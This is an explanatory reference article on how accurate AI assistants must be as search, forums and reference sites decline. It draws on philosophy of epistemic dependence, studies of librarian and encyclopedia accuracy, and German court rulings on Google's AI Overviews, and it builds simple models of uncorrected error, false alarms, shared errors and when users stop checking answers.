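# How reliable AI assistants must be when search, forums and reference sites decline

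## How people check answers, and what they depend on

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in ordinary language, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Assistants make mistakes, which people have long caught by checking fallback sources such as search engines, forums, encyclopedias and official pages. Comparing an assistant's answer with one of these sources before relying on it is a cross-check. If the fallback sources get worse, or people stop using them, more of the assistant's errors go unnoticed. The assistant then has to make fewer errors to keep people as well informed as before. How many fewer depends on how many errors the fallback sources had helped people catch.

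Someone who takes low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack may want to know whether they can also take ibuprofen for a headache. In *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells consumers that they can use both, but that ibuprofen may interfere with aspirin's benefit to the heart, so they should ask a doctor about timing. The FDA gives the timing in a paper for health professionals, *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006). Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that start clots. Ibuprofen temporarily binds near the same spot on the enzyme and probably blocks the aspirin, and by the time it detaches, the body has cleared some of the aspirin. For a single 400 mg dose of ibuprofen, the FDA advises taking it at least 30 minutes after ordinary aspirin or at least 8 hours before it.

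A search on whether aspirin can be taken with ibuprofen can return pages from several publishers. Patient.info's *Can I take Aspirin and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) advises people on daily aspirin to avoid ibuprofen. It advises those who must take both to take the aspirin first and then wait "at least 30 minutes to 2 hours". *What aspirin is for*, from Britain's National Health Service, lists ibuprofen among the medicines that may not mix well with aspirin, gives no intervals, and refers people to a pharmacist or doctor. The searcher can see who published each page, sometimes when, and that the publishers' advice differs.

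On a forum, the searcher can see who is answering. HealthTap's *Can i take an advil (ibuprofen) for headache* has three answers from 2014 and 2018, two of them under the names of doctors who specialize in orofacial pain and integrative medicine. Two answers are "yes" and one is "probably", but none mentions that ibuprofen can stop aspirin from working. Another HealthTap thread, *If you take ibuprofen daily should you still take a baby aspirin*, does include the warning. Its advice is to take aspirin an hour before ibuprofen or at least four hours after it, but four hours is well inside the window in which the FDA reports interference.

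An online encyclopedia's article on ibuprofen gives both of the FDA's intervals, adds that they don't apply to coated aspirin, and cites the 2006 paper in a footnote. Few readers will follow the footnote. Those who do will also learn what the FDA did not know, such as whether the interaction leads to more heart attacks, which no clinical trial had tested.

An assistant gives a single answer in fluent prose, with or without links. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thai, Copilot cited websites, but the tested versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave no citations. Without links, a person can judge the answer only by its wording. The assistant has one advantage over the other three, because the person can ask a follow-up question ("mine is the coated kind, does that matter?"). But the reply comes from the same system as the original answer.

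### The two jobs of a fallback source

People use fallback sources in place of the assistant when it is unavailable, declines to answer, or gives an answer they already distrust. These sources also expose the assistant's errors by contradicting answers people would otherwise have believed. Unlike in the first case, people have no warning of these errors, so they discover them only if they open a source when nothing seems wrong.

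A source can lose its ability to replace an assistant's answer and still expose mistakes in it, or the reverse. The NHS page is a poor replacement because it lacks instructions on when to take the tablet, but it would directly contradict an assistant that denied any interaction. The encyclopedia article is a good replacement because it has the whole answer. But if the assistant took its answer from that article, or from the FDA paper behind it, any mistake in the paper would appear in both places, and checking the article wouldn't reveal it. The first HealthTap thread is worse than useless for exposing mistakes, because if an assistant had left out the interaction, three agreeing answers would look like confirmation.

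### Relying on people whose evidence one cannot judge

People with a headache won't run platelet tests to check what they read, so however many pages they open, they still rely on what someone else says. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on others for beliefs whose grounds one cannot examine or judge oneself. The standard account is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985).

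Hardwig considers a person A who has evidence for a claim and a person B who believes the claim without having the evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief is also rational if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim. B's reasons are unusual because they are about A. They support the view that A has carried out the inquiry that the question requires. The case for the claim rests on that inquiry and gets no stronger when B learns about A. A chain of people who each trust the next therefore doesn't support the claim unless someone at the end of it holds the evidence.

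Hardwig argues that B can rationally rely on A even when B is unable to understand A's evidence, mainly because the alternative is absurd. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person could check, so if only first-hand evidence counted, beliefs would become less rational as knowledge grew. Someone who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Scientists also have to rely on each other. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

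In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi accepts that laypeople depend on experts but rejects the idea that they have no evidence. This disagreement makes little difference to cross-checking. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that the dispute about the word "evidence" could be settled either way, and says most of his argument holds as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

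Hardwig argues that a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist only extends and refines their reliance on doctors. By the same reasoning, someone who compares an assistant's answer with the NHS page now depends on both. The comparison is worth something if the second source rests on its own inquiry, and less if it doesn't (how much less is discussed later). Hardwig also grants that deference has limits. Laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks, and when the best experts disagree, a rational layperson suspends belief or, if that is impossible, admits to choosing on some other basis.

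In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's point to AI systems and ask what would justify trusting them. An assistant does not fit the role of A well, because it did not run the platelet studies itself. On a question like this one, it is more like a family doctor who passes on what cardiologists think, and the person asking still needs some way to tell whether the answer comes from an expert.

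In practice, people base their trust on what they can see. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants a simulated course-planning session with a human advisor, with or without AI support. Every participant got a correct schedule, but those who had seen the advisor miss an invalid course trusted the advisor less. Trust in the AI did not rise when it visibly corrected the mistake. The study covered only one low-stakes task, but it is a clear example of trust depending on what people saw, because the final schedules were equally good.

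### When the cues themselves are bad

Hardwig assumes that a layperson can generally find somebody better informed. In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) asks what happens when a person's environment makes that hard. In his opening example, a tourist reasons well but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with the map from the tourist office. Levy thinks many badly supported beliefs arise this way, when people sensibly rely on misleading signs of who is reliable.

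Other philosophers had proposed signs that ordinary people could use to identify real experts: credentials, track record, skill in argument, agreement with other experts, and intellectual honesty. Levy objects that people with something to sell or a cause to promote imitate all of these signs. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change" whose reports copied the format of the real panel's. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Levy calls this epistemic pollution. People believe the imitations, and once they learn that imitations exist, they trust genuine sources less.

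On this account, being careful only partly protects people from error. Levy cites modeling work by O'Connor and Weatherall in which propagandists promote only real, well-conducted studies that happen to have reached the wrong result. Policy makers in the model grow increasingly confident in the false view, even though they also hear directly from the scientists, who are converging on the truth. Levy expects well-educated readers to go wrong sometimes too, because they do well mostly by deferring to the right institutions and can't always tell which those are.

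Levy establishes a mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it misleads people with everyday questions. Levy admits to being "long on argument and assertion" at this point in the book, and then offers mainly historical cases, mostly about contested public science, such as the campaign to cast doubt on acid rain. The HealthTap thread shows a milder version of the problem that doesn't require a deceiver. The doctors' names and specialties are the sort of cue a careful person would look for, but their answers leave out the important part.

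### Where an assistant's answer comes from

An assistant draws its answers from two sources, one of which is its training. Developers train a large language model, the program at the core of the assistant, on very large collections of text. Marchal and colleagues explain that the model comes to hold a great deal of information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A question can draw out that information, but without a record of which page it came from.

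AI assistants can also answer from retrieved documents. The system runs a search, ranks the results, and gives selected passages to the model, which writes an answer from them, often with links. This gives the model access to newer material and something to cite. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that retrieval also shifts the risk of error rather than removing it. The system can miss the right page or rank a bad one too highly, and the model can combine good pages wrongly. They add that a linked document makes a claim seem more authoritative even when the cited passage doesn't justify it.

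Both stores draw heavily on the web, where people also go to check answers. The sites that Copilot cited in the Thai study included Drugs.com, WebMD, the NHS and Pantip, a popular Thai discussion forum. Someone who doubted one of those answers and checked the NHS site could easily have reread the assistant's own source.

Four properties of an assistant's answers are easy to run together, and the rest of the argument needs them apart.

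- Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, for a stated kind of question. The kind of question matters, and so does the method of marking. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, the researchers compared individual statements with drug fact sheets and got averages of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. An answer can contain nine true statements and one that harms somebody, so these are not shares of answers that were safe to follow.
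- Grounding is whether the sources an assistant links to support what it says. The 30-minute rule with a link to the NHS page would be accurate (for ordinary aspirin) and badly grounded, since that page has no intervals.
- Calibration is whether stated confidence matches how often the assistant is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct.
- Abstention is declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. The FDA does this itself for coated aspirin, on the ground that the available data don't support a recommendation. In one study the interference appeared even when people took ibuprofen 2, 7 and 12 hours after the coated tablet.

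Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that accuracy should not stand in for other aspects of trustworthiness. A system can overstate its certainty in a correct answer, or properly flag a wrong answer as unverified. They also hold that citations are not enough unless the person can tell whether the source supports the specific claim. Their framework sets out principles but no scoring method. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) comes closer to a test. It sorts recommendations by whether they are supported in every version of the situation the person described or only in some more specific versions. The ibuprofen intervals belong to the second, more fragile group, because "I take aspirin every day" covers both ordinary and coated tablets, and the advice holds for only one of them.

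The value of abstention also depends on fallback sources. An assistant that declines to answer a question about coated aspirin avoids an error, but the person still has a headache and needs another source for the answer.

### Four ways a source can decline

"The web is getting worse" could mean several things, and they do different damage. (Whether each of them has happened, and how far, is a matter for measurement, and it is disputed whether the web has become less accurate at all.)

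- A source can lose accuracy, so that more of what it contains is wrong. This hurts both jobs.
- It can stop covering new matters. A forum whose last useful answers date from 2018 can still expose a mistake about aspirin, but it has nothing on a drug that reached pharmacies this year.
- It can become harder to find. The FDA's paper may be as good as it was in 2006 and still do no work if it sits beneath a page of weaker results, or beneath an AI summary that satisfies most people before they scroll.
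- It can lose independence, because its writers now take their answers from an assistant, or from the same few pages that the assistant uses. Such a source remains a decent replacement and exposes less and less.

A source can become more accurate but less useful for checking an assistant. If HealthTap's doctors began pasting in answers from a good assistant, the thread about ibuprofen and headaches would probably improve, because it would include the missing warning about aspirin, but it would be a much weaker check on that assistant.

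## Choosing the standard an assistant must meet

An assistant that answers 95 of every 100 questions correctly may be reliable enough for settling a bet but far too unreliable for questions about aspirin. We have to decide what "reliable enough" means before we can calculate how accurate an assistant must be. There are four plausible standards: an assistant must keep errors below a limit based on the harm they do, be as reliable as the source it replaces, leave people no more misinformed than they were before search, forums and reference sites declined, or give answers people can check, however accurate those answers are.

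Two of these standards depend on uncorrected error, the share of questions on which a person ends up with a wrong answer after any checking. This share is lower than the assistant's own error rate if people's checks remove more mistakes than they introduce.

### A ceiling based on harm

The most direct approach is to decide how much uncorrected error is acceptable for a given use (the tolerated error) and require the assistant to stay below it. A wrong opening time for a museum costs someone a bus fare, so a tolerated error of 1 in 20 might be acceptable. A wrong answer about spacing aspirin and ibuprofen could leave someone with less protection against a heart attack, so the tolerated error should be much lower. This approach sets the strictest requirements where mistakes do the most harm, and it doesn't excuse a bad assistant even if older sources were bad too.

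Setting a ceiling takes evidence that often doesn't exist. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examines the rules and guidelines on AI in New York's courts and divides failure into three things to measure: how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely somebody is to catch it before it does harm. Studies of legal AI tools had measured only how often, and only for particular tools at single points in time. Without figures on severity, whoever sets the ceiling is partly guessing. The New York documents call for error rates and lists of tools not to use, but Williams found that nobody had produced them.

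A ceiling also doesn't account for what people will do without the assistant. Williams reports that low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and that in many cases an AI model is the only help available. Suppose a developer withdraws an assistant because 5% of its legal answers leave people misinformed and the ceiling is 1%. This prevents those wrong answers, but many more people lose access to correct ones.

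### Matching the source it replaces

People who used to ask a librarian and now ask an assistant lose no accuracy as long as the assistant is right at least as often. This standard doesn't require anyone to assign a value to harm, and an imperfect assistant can meet it if the source it replaced was worse. But the standard may be low, because some respected sources made more mistakes than their reputation suggests.

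For library reference desks, the best-known figure is the "55 percent rule", which Hernon and McClure proposed in 1986. Tewell (2010) reviews their study in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Hernon and McClure trained graduate students to pose as ordinary users and ask staff 15 factual and bibliographic questions at each of 26 American public and academic libraries. Each library held government documents that answered every question. The staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Across this study and earlier ones of the same kind, staff answered 50% to 62% of questions correctly.

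The test probably made librarians look worse than they were because it asked about government documents, which take extra expertise to search. Most people at a reference desk ask something more routine, and Tewell agrees with an earlier critic that routine questions would have raised the score dramatically. The students may also have sometimes asked support staff by mistake. Another critic, Hubbertz, argued that such tests are better for ranking libraries than for judging the quality of their service, and that this one was seriously flawed because different staff got different questions.

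The 62% score also treats two kinds of failure as the same, and the difference matters for assistants. In about a third of the failures, the staff said they didn't know or that the library had no suitable source, so the person got no answer but wasn't misinformed. In 64% of failures, or about a quarter of all questions, the staff gave wrong information. About 72% of the answers they actually gave were right. An assistant that answered every question and got 70% right would beat the librarians' 62% but misinform more people.

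Encyclopedias did better, although it is hard to say by how much. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in the journal Nature in 2005, compared science entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Nature's news staff sent 50 pairs of entries to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from, and got 42 usable reviews. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three per entry). They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

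Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006 and published a rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), complaining that Nature hadn't verified its reviewers' claims. One reviewer had marked Britannica wrong for dating a book by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar to 1942 rather than 1943. Britannica cited the Library of Congress in support of its date, according to Newswatch's *Britannica bites back in Wikipedia row* (2006). Nature (2006) conceded in its reply that it hadn't checked the claims, but argued that reviewers who didn't know which encyclopedia each entry came from had no reason to be harder on one than on the other.

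That defends the ranking well but the totals less well, since careless reviewers would inflate both encyclopedias' totals. Another of Britannica's complaints does bear on the ranking. In a few cases Nature had used entries from Britannica's Book of the Year and its Student Encyclopedia, which could have hurt only Britannica's score. Nature answered that it was comparing what the two websites offered on each topic, and that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. Even if Britannica was right about all of those, more than 60 of the 123 would stand, or about one and a half per entry.

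Neither of Nature's error totals gives an accuracy rate, because the journal did not count correct statements. An entry with four errors might contain 40 claims or 400. Anyone who wants an assistant to be "as accurate as Wikipedia" would need a new test that scores both on the same questions.

For many people, an assistant replaces a page of search results. A fair comparison would give the same questions to two groups, one with an assistant and one with ordinary search, and mark the answer each person settled on. Testing the assistant alone doesn't show how it compares with search. The startup Oumi found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered 91% of test questions correctly when they ran on an earlier model, Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't examine whether people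 would have got better answers from ordinary results. Testing the top-ranked page wouldn't show this either, because people can choose a different page, misread what they find or give up.

The choice of questions could also determine whether assistants or search scores higher. Oumi used SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong during screening. Such a set would favor search, because OpenAI picked questions that were hard for AI models rather than hard to look up.

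### No more uncorrected error than before

Even if an assistant is as reliable as the source it replaces, people can end up worse informed, because more of its mistakes go uncorrected when fallback sources decline. One could therefore require that uncorrected error be no higher than it was before the decline. This protects people from a loss they would be unlikely to notice, without requiring anyone to put a value on harm.

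A wrong answer does the user the same harm whoever caused the other sources to decline. Developers can still object that they shouldn't have to make up for a decline they didn't cause. That objection is weaker if assistants drew readers away from those sources, but this is disputed. Google has consistently rejected studies that found AI Overviews reduce traffic to other websites.

Using the past error rate as the baseline is harder to defend. It requires figures on how often people checked answers and what errors they caught, which researchers can now only estimate if nobody collected them at the time. The past rate also has no special merit. If people used to end up wrong on 10% of their questions about drug interactions, an assistant could meet this standard by keeping them at 10%. People probably also ask assistants some questions they would never have looked up, and these have no past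 error rate to preserve.

### Answers that people can check

If an assistant's answers must be checkable, nobody has to estimate its accuracy in advance. The assistant's average score is of little use to someone with a single question. If the answer links to a page that settles the question, they can check that answer, even on a subject where nobody has tested the assistant. The main objection is that people may not check, and Google has had to argue about this in court.

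Two publishing companies in Munich sued Google over AI Overviews from January 2026. The overviews appeared when someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. They began with "Yes" and wrongly linked the publishers to fraudulent schemes. Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that the text summarized other people's pages, could check those pages, and knew not to trust AI output blindly.

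In May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected this defense. The judges granted that users might be able to check the links, but held that someone who makes a statement generally remains liable for it even if further research could refute it. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to look further. The judges also reasoned that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link each time. Google told reporters that it would appeal (Connor, 2026).

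A few days later, a Berlin court took a view closer to Google's in a trademark case brought by a perfume company. Briffa's *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?* reports that, in the court's view, links, snippets and preview images made it clear to users that the content came from other sites. But the AI had apparently summarized those sites fairly accurately, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. Users who know they are reading a summary still can't tell from that whether it is accurate.

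Both courts were deciding who is liable. As an argument about reliability, Google's defense also requires, among other conditions, that the linked pages bear on the claim. In the Munich case, the first source in the overview was a law firm's warning about other companies, which didn't mention the publishers. Readers who opened it might have become suspicious. But missing support is a poor warning sign if it is also common among correct answers. In Oumi's test of Gemini 3, people who rejected every answer that the links didn't fully support would have rejected 56% of the correct ones.

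People also have to open the links, even when nothing looks wrong. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a Reuters Institute survey in which only 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to original news sources, though most respondents don't use chatbots for news every week. Google's notice that AI responses may include mistakes appears under right and wrong overviews alike, so people can't use it to decide which ones to check.

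Even people who open every link will miss a mistake that the linked page repeats, and they can easily miss an omission. Williams contrasts a legal document that cites an invented case, which a lawyer can look up, with one that leaves out a precedent the court has to follow. Nothing in the second document points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Similarly, if an assistant advised waiting 30 minutes after taking aspirin before taking ibuprofen and linked to a page about ordinary aspirin, the page would confirm the advice, and someone who takes coated tablets would not learn about the exception.

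Google's defense also holds only if the people who can check an overview are the ones its mistakes would harm. The harm to the publishers came from strangers who believed the overview, so opening every link themselves would not have helped the publishers.

Williams explains that under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI, how much lawyers must verify a tool's output depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less when earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on it. On this approach, checking and accuracy can partly substitute for each other, so links reduce the accuracy an assistant needs only to the extent that people use them and catch mistakes.

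### Four verdicts on one assistant

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant answers 1,000 questions about whether people can take two common medicines together. Two years ago, it got 60 wrong, and people caught 20 of those errors by checking other sources, leaving 40 uncorrected. It now gets 50 wrong, but the sources people check have declined, so they catch only 5 and miss 45. Every answer links to a page that would settle the question. Before the assistant existed, people asked on a forum, where 150 of the answers were wrong. A panel of pharmacists decides that people should accept at most 10 uncorrected errors per 1,000 answers. For simplicity, we assume that no check leads anyone to abandon a correct answer.

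| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling based on harm | 45 uncorrected errors, with a limit of 10 | Fails |
| Matching the source it replaces | 50 wrong answers, compared with the forum's 150 | Passes |
| No more uncorrected error than before | 45 uncorrected errors, compared with 40 two years ago | Fails |
| Answers that people can check | All 1,000 have a link that would settle the question | Passes |

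Although the assistant improved, people ended up worse informed than they were two years ago. If people keep catching one mistake in ten, the developer would have to cut the wrong answers from 50 to 44 to return to the earlier level, and to 11 to satisfy the pharmacists.

Which verdict matters depends on the decision. People with a headache who are choosing between the forum and the assistant are better off with the assistant, because it is wrong a third as often. A health service deciding whether to recommend the assistant to patients has more reason to follow the pharmacists. Someone who wants to know whether the decline of other sources has done damage should compare the 45 with the 40. The links help with all of these decisions if people open them, but their presence alone is little evidence of how many people end up with a wrong answer.

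### One person and a billion questions

A person who asks this assistant one question a month will end up with a wrong answer about once every two years. At the same rate, a billion questions a day would produce 45 million uncorrected errors a day. Suppose one in a million of those errors puts somebody in the hospital. The person who asks one question a month then has about a one in two million chance of being hospitalized by an error each year, which few people would worry about, but 45 people are hospitalized every day.

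The Decoder makes a similar argument about AI Overviews, which at 91% accuracy would still give millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate is rough because SimpleQA's questions are harder than most searches. More importantly, a large total doesn't show that an assistant is worse than the source it replaces. In the example, the forum would have given 150 million wrong answers to the same billion questions, and the assistant 50 million.

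Scale makes small improvements more valuable. If uncorrected errors fell from 45 to 44 per 1,000, no individual would notice, but there would be a million fewer errors a day. A developer or regulator therefore has reason to set a stricter limit on errors than any one user would ask for.

A single system can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. People who got bad information at one of Hernon and McClure's 26 libraries could have asked a different librarian at another. AI Overviews do vary, sometimes between identical searches seconds apart, but in the Munich case, searches on January 20, January 26 and February 10 all produced similar accusations. Three searches are a small sample, but they suggest that many of the people who looked up those publishers in those weeks may have read the same false claims, even if Google's error rate across all searches was tiny.

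## Calculating the accuracy required

With a tolerated error of 2%, the error rate we can allow the assistant can be higher or lower than 2%, because people's checks remove some errors and add others. The formula here is a simple model made for this reference, not an established result, so we build it one step at a time.

### From mistakes made to mistakes that survive

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, so its accuracy, a, is 0.95. People check 40% of the answers (the check rate, c, is 0.4). When they check a wrong answer, they find and correct the mistake 80% of the time (the catch rate, d, is 0.8). Of the 50 mistakes, people check 20 and catch 16, and 34 survive. The uncorrected error, R, is therefore 3.4%. In general:

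R = (1 − a)(1 − c·d)

If R must not exceed the tolerated error, τ, the accuracy required is:

a ≥ 1 − τ/(1 − c·d)

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use an equivalent formula for paid workers who correct an AI system's output, except that their workers catch more mistakes the more effort they make. We assume for now that people check wrong answers as often as right ones and that no check leads anyone to drop a right answer. With τ at 2%, the formula gives these results:

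| Answers people check | Catch rate | Mistakes allowed per 1,000 answers | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 200 | 80% |
| All | 0.5 | 40 | 96% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 29 | 97.1% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 24 | 97.6% |
| None | n/a | 20 | 98% |

If everyone checks everything and the catch rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the developer has to eliminate four of every five mistakes to keep people as well informed as before. If people check only 40% of answers and the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, eliminating about one mistake in five is enough. The decline of fallback sources matters most to people who check. It doesn't affect people who never check, but they already needed an accuracy of 98%.

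The check rate and the catch rate affect uncorrected error only through their product. Checking half as many answers has the same effect as using sources that expose half as many mistakes. If we know only that uncorrected error has risen, we can't tell from the formula whether the sources got worse or people stopped opening them.

The 40% could also be an average over people with different habits. If 40% of users check every answer and the rest check none, an assistant with 97.6% accuracy and a catch rate of 0.4 meets the 2% limit overall. But users who never check are wrong on 2.4% of their questions, compared with 1.4% for those who always check. To keep everyone within the limit, the assistant would need 98% accuracy.

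A ceiling based on harm gives τ directly. Under the standard of no more uncorrected error than before, τ is the old value of R, and we can compare the two periods without calculating it. The assistant's new error rate can be at most (1 − c·d before)/(1 − c·d now) times its old one. In the earlier example about common medicines, this factor is 0.667/0.9, or 0.74, which is how we got from 60 mistakes to 44.

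### Checks that replace right answers with wrong ones

Someone whose assistant correctly warned them about taking ibuprofen with daily aspirin may drop the warning after reading the HealthTap thread that approves of it. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct answers that a check leads people to reject for a wrong one. With false alarms, the formula becomes:

R = (1 − a)(1 − c·d) + a·c·f

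A check now removes some errors and adds others. It reduces error only if (1 − a)d is greater than a·f, which means that accuracy, a, must be below d/(d + f). With a catch rate, d, of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate, f, of 0.02, checks help as long as the assistant is less than 97.6% accurate. Above that, false alarms add more errors than the checks remove.

When c(d + f) is below 1, the required accuracy is (1 − c·d − τ)/(1 − c·d − c·f). If people check 40% of answers with those two rates, a 2% limit requires 98.2% accuracy. This is higher than both the 97.1% required without false alarms and the 98% required if nobody checked.

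Sometimes even a perfect assistant isn't accurate enough, because checking its answers introduces errors. The error that remains is c·f, where c is the share of answers people check and f is how often a check leads them to reject a right answer. If people check half the answers and reject 5% of the right ones they check, they end up wrong on 2.5% of their questions, so improving the assistant can't meet a target of 2%.

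The same condition appears in research on software that checks its own work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) splits each of our two rates into the chance that a checker flags an answer and the chance that the resulting change repairs or damages it. Dastidar's company, Leni, sells the system tested in the paper. On spreadsheet tasks, the checker flagged about 20% of real errors and the system repaired about 75% of those, for a catch rate of only 0.15. Checking still helped slightly, saving 6 of 400 tasks, because the researchers observed no case in which a false alarm damaged correct work.

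A check can be much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and still help if a false alarm only makes people try again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a system that discards rejected answers and generates new ones. Each time the checker accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is wrong are multiplied by the checker's chance of accepting a wrong answer divided by its chance of accepting a right one. The check therefore helps whenever the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, however accurate the system already is. Our condition is stricter because we defined a false alarm as ending in a wrong answer. Someone who asks a pharmacist after finding that a forum contradicts the assistant is closer to the system that retries.

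For a given level of ability, people can catch more of an assistant's mistakes only by also rejecting more of its right answers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models this with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell right from wrong and their readiness to object as separate quantities. Suppose a person's ability, which the theory calls sensitivity, is 2. If they object readily enough to catch 88% of mistakes, they also reject 20% of right answers. They can reduce these false alarms to 5% by catching only 64% of mistakes, or to 1% by catching only 37%. If every false alarm ends in a wrong answer and the assistant is 90% accurate, objecting readily enough to catch 88% of mistakes does more harm than good, while the other two approaches help. If the assistant is 98% accurate, all three do more harm than good. People therefore need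 to be surer before overruling a more accurate assistant.

### Sources that repeat the mistake

A check can't expose a mistake that the source repeats. If d₀ is the catch rate for mistakes the source does not repeat, and s is the share of the assistant's errors that it does repeat (the shared-error fraction), then:

d = d₀(1 − s)

Suppose everyone checks, d₀ is 0.9, and the source initially shares none of the assistant's errors. If the source later shares 44% of them, the catch rate falls to 0.5 and the accuracy required rises from 80% to 96%, even if the source's own accuracy hasn't changed.

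False alarms also become rarer when a source copies the assistant, because the source repeats the right answers as well as the wrong ones. If it repeats everything, checking it neither corrects errors nor introduces them. The check only takes time, and perhaps leaves people more confident than they should be.

The formula applies to a single source. Opening ten pages and going with the majority helps a great deal if their writers worked independently, but not if too many of them used the same assistant. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, calculates where the majority stops being reliable for a large body of research papers. If independent papers are each right with probability q, the majority is right as long as the share of papers that adopt one AI's answer is below 1 − 1/(2q). For papers that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. Above the limit, the majority is only as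 reliable as the AI, however many papers there are, because the independent papers can no longer outvote the AI when it is wrong. As copying spreads, a person who compares many pages could therefore notice no loss for years and then quickly lose most of the protection.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

So far we have treated the check rate as fixed, but people decide whether to check, and a better assistant gives them less reason to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes erred. Participants accepted fewer of its wrong answers when its explanations were easier to check, and when a correct solution paid more. This shows that people respond to the effort of checking and the reward for a correct solution,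 though not that they weigh them precisely.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $100, a check costs $1 of time and effort, and the catch rate d is 0.8. If we ignore false alarms, checking an assistant with accuracy a saves (1 − a) × 0.8 × $100 on average, which is more than $1 only if the assistant is wrong more than 1.25% of the time. A user who knows these figures stops checking once accuracy passes 98.75%. In general, with loss L and cost k, checking is worthwhile as long as accuracy is below 1 − k/(d·L).

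| | 98.7% accurate | 98.8% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
| Uncorrected error | 0.26% | 1.2% |
| Expected loss from errors | $0.26 | $1.20 |
| Cost of checking | $1.00 | $0 |
| Expected total cost | $1.26 | $1.20 |

Although the assistant got slightly better, people now end up with a wrong answer more than four times as often. They reasonably stopped checking its answers because doing so was not worth it. To return the uncorrected error rate to 0.26% without any checking, the developer would have to raise accuracy to 99.74%.

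There may therefore be no single accuracy above which an assistant is good enough. With a tolerated error of 1%, assistants with accuracy between 95% and 98.75% pass because people check their answers. Those between 98.75% and 99% fail, and those at 99% or more pass.

The accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. This threshold is 75% if a wrong answer costs $5 and about 99.99% if it costs $10,000. It also depends on the fallback sources. If the share of errors that users catch by checking falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for a $100 loss falls from 98.75% to 97.5%. Users of an assistant with 98% accuracy would then stop checking, and their uncorrected error rate would rise from 0.4% to 2%. If they kept checking with the worse sources, it would rise only to 1.2%.

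Kuhle derives nearly the same rule for readers of research papers, who trust a paper without checking it once the author's reliability exceeds 1 minus the cost of checking divided by the damage from an error. With our $1 cost and $100 damage, that threshold is 99% rather than our 98.75%, because Kuhle assumes that a check finds every error. A footnote allows for imperfect checks, and a detection chance of 0.8 gives our figure. Kuhle's readers can also ignore a source that is too unreliable to be worth checking, a choice our model lacks. They check only the authors in between, and that range narrows from both ends as their attention becomes scarcer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) arrives at a similar policy for AI reasoning: run a cheap check first, accept answers that score high, reject those that score low, and run a thorough check only on the rest.

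The sudden jump in our example comes partly from our simplifying assumptions that every user faces the same costs and that a check is all or nothing. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which has the closest published model to ours, lets workers choose how hard to check. One of its curves for the catch rate is 1 − e^(−αx), where x is effort and α is the worker's skill at finding mistakes. If effort costs k per unit and we ignore the cost of redoing the work, a user who minimizes their own costs will choose x so that uncorrected error equals k/(α·L).

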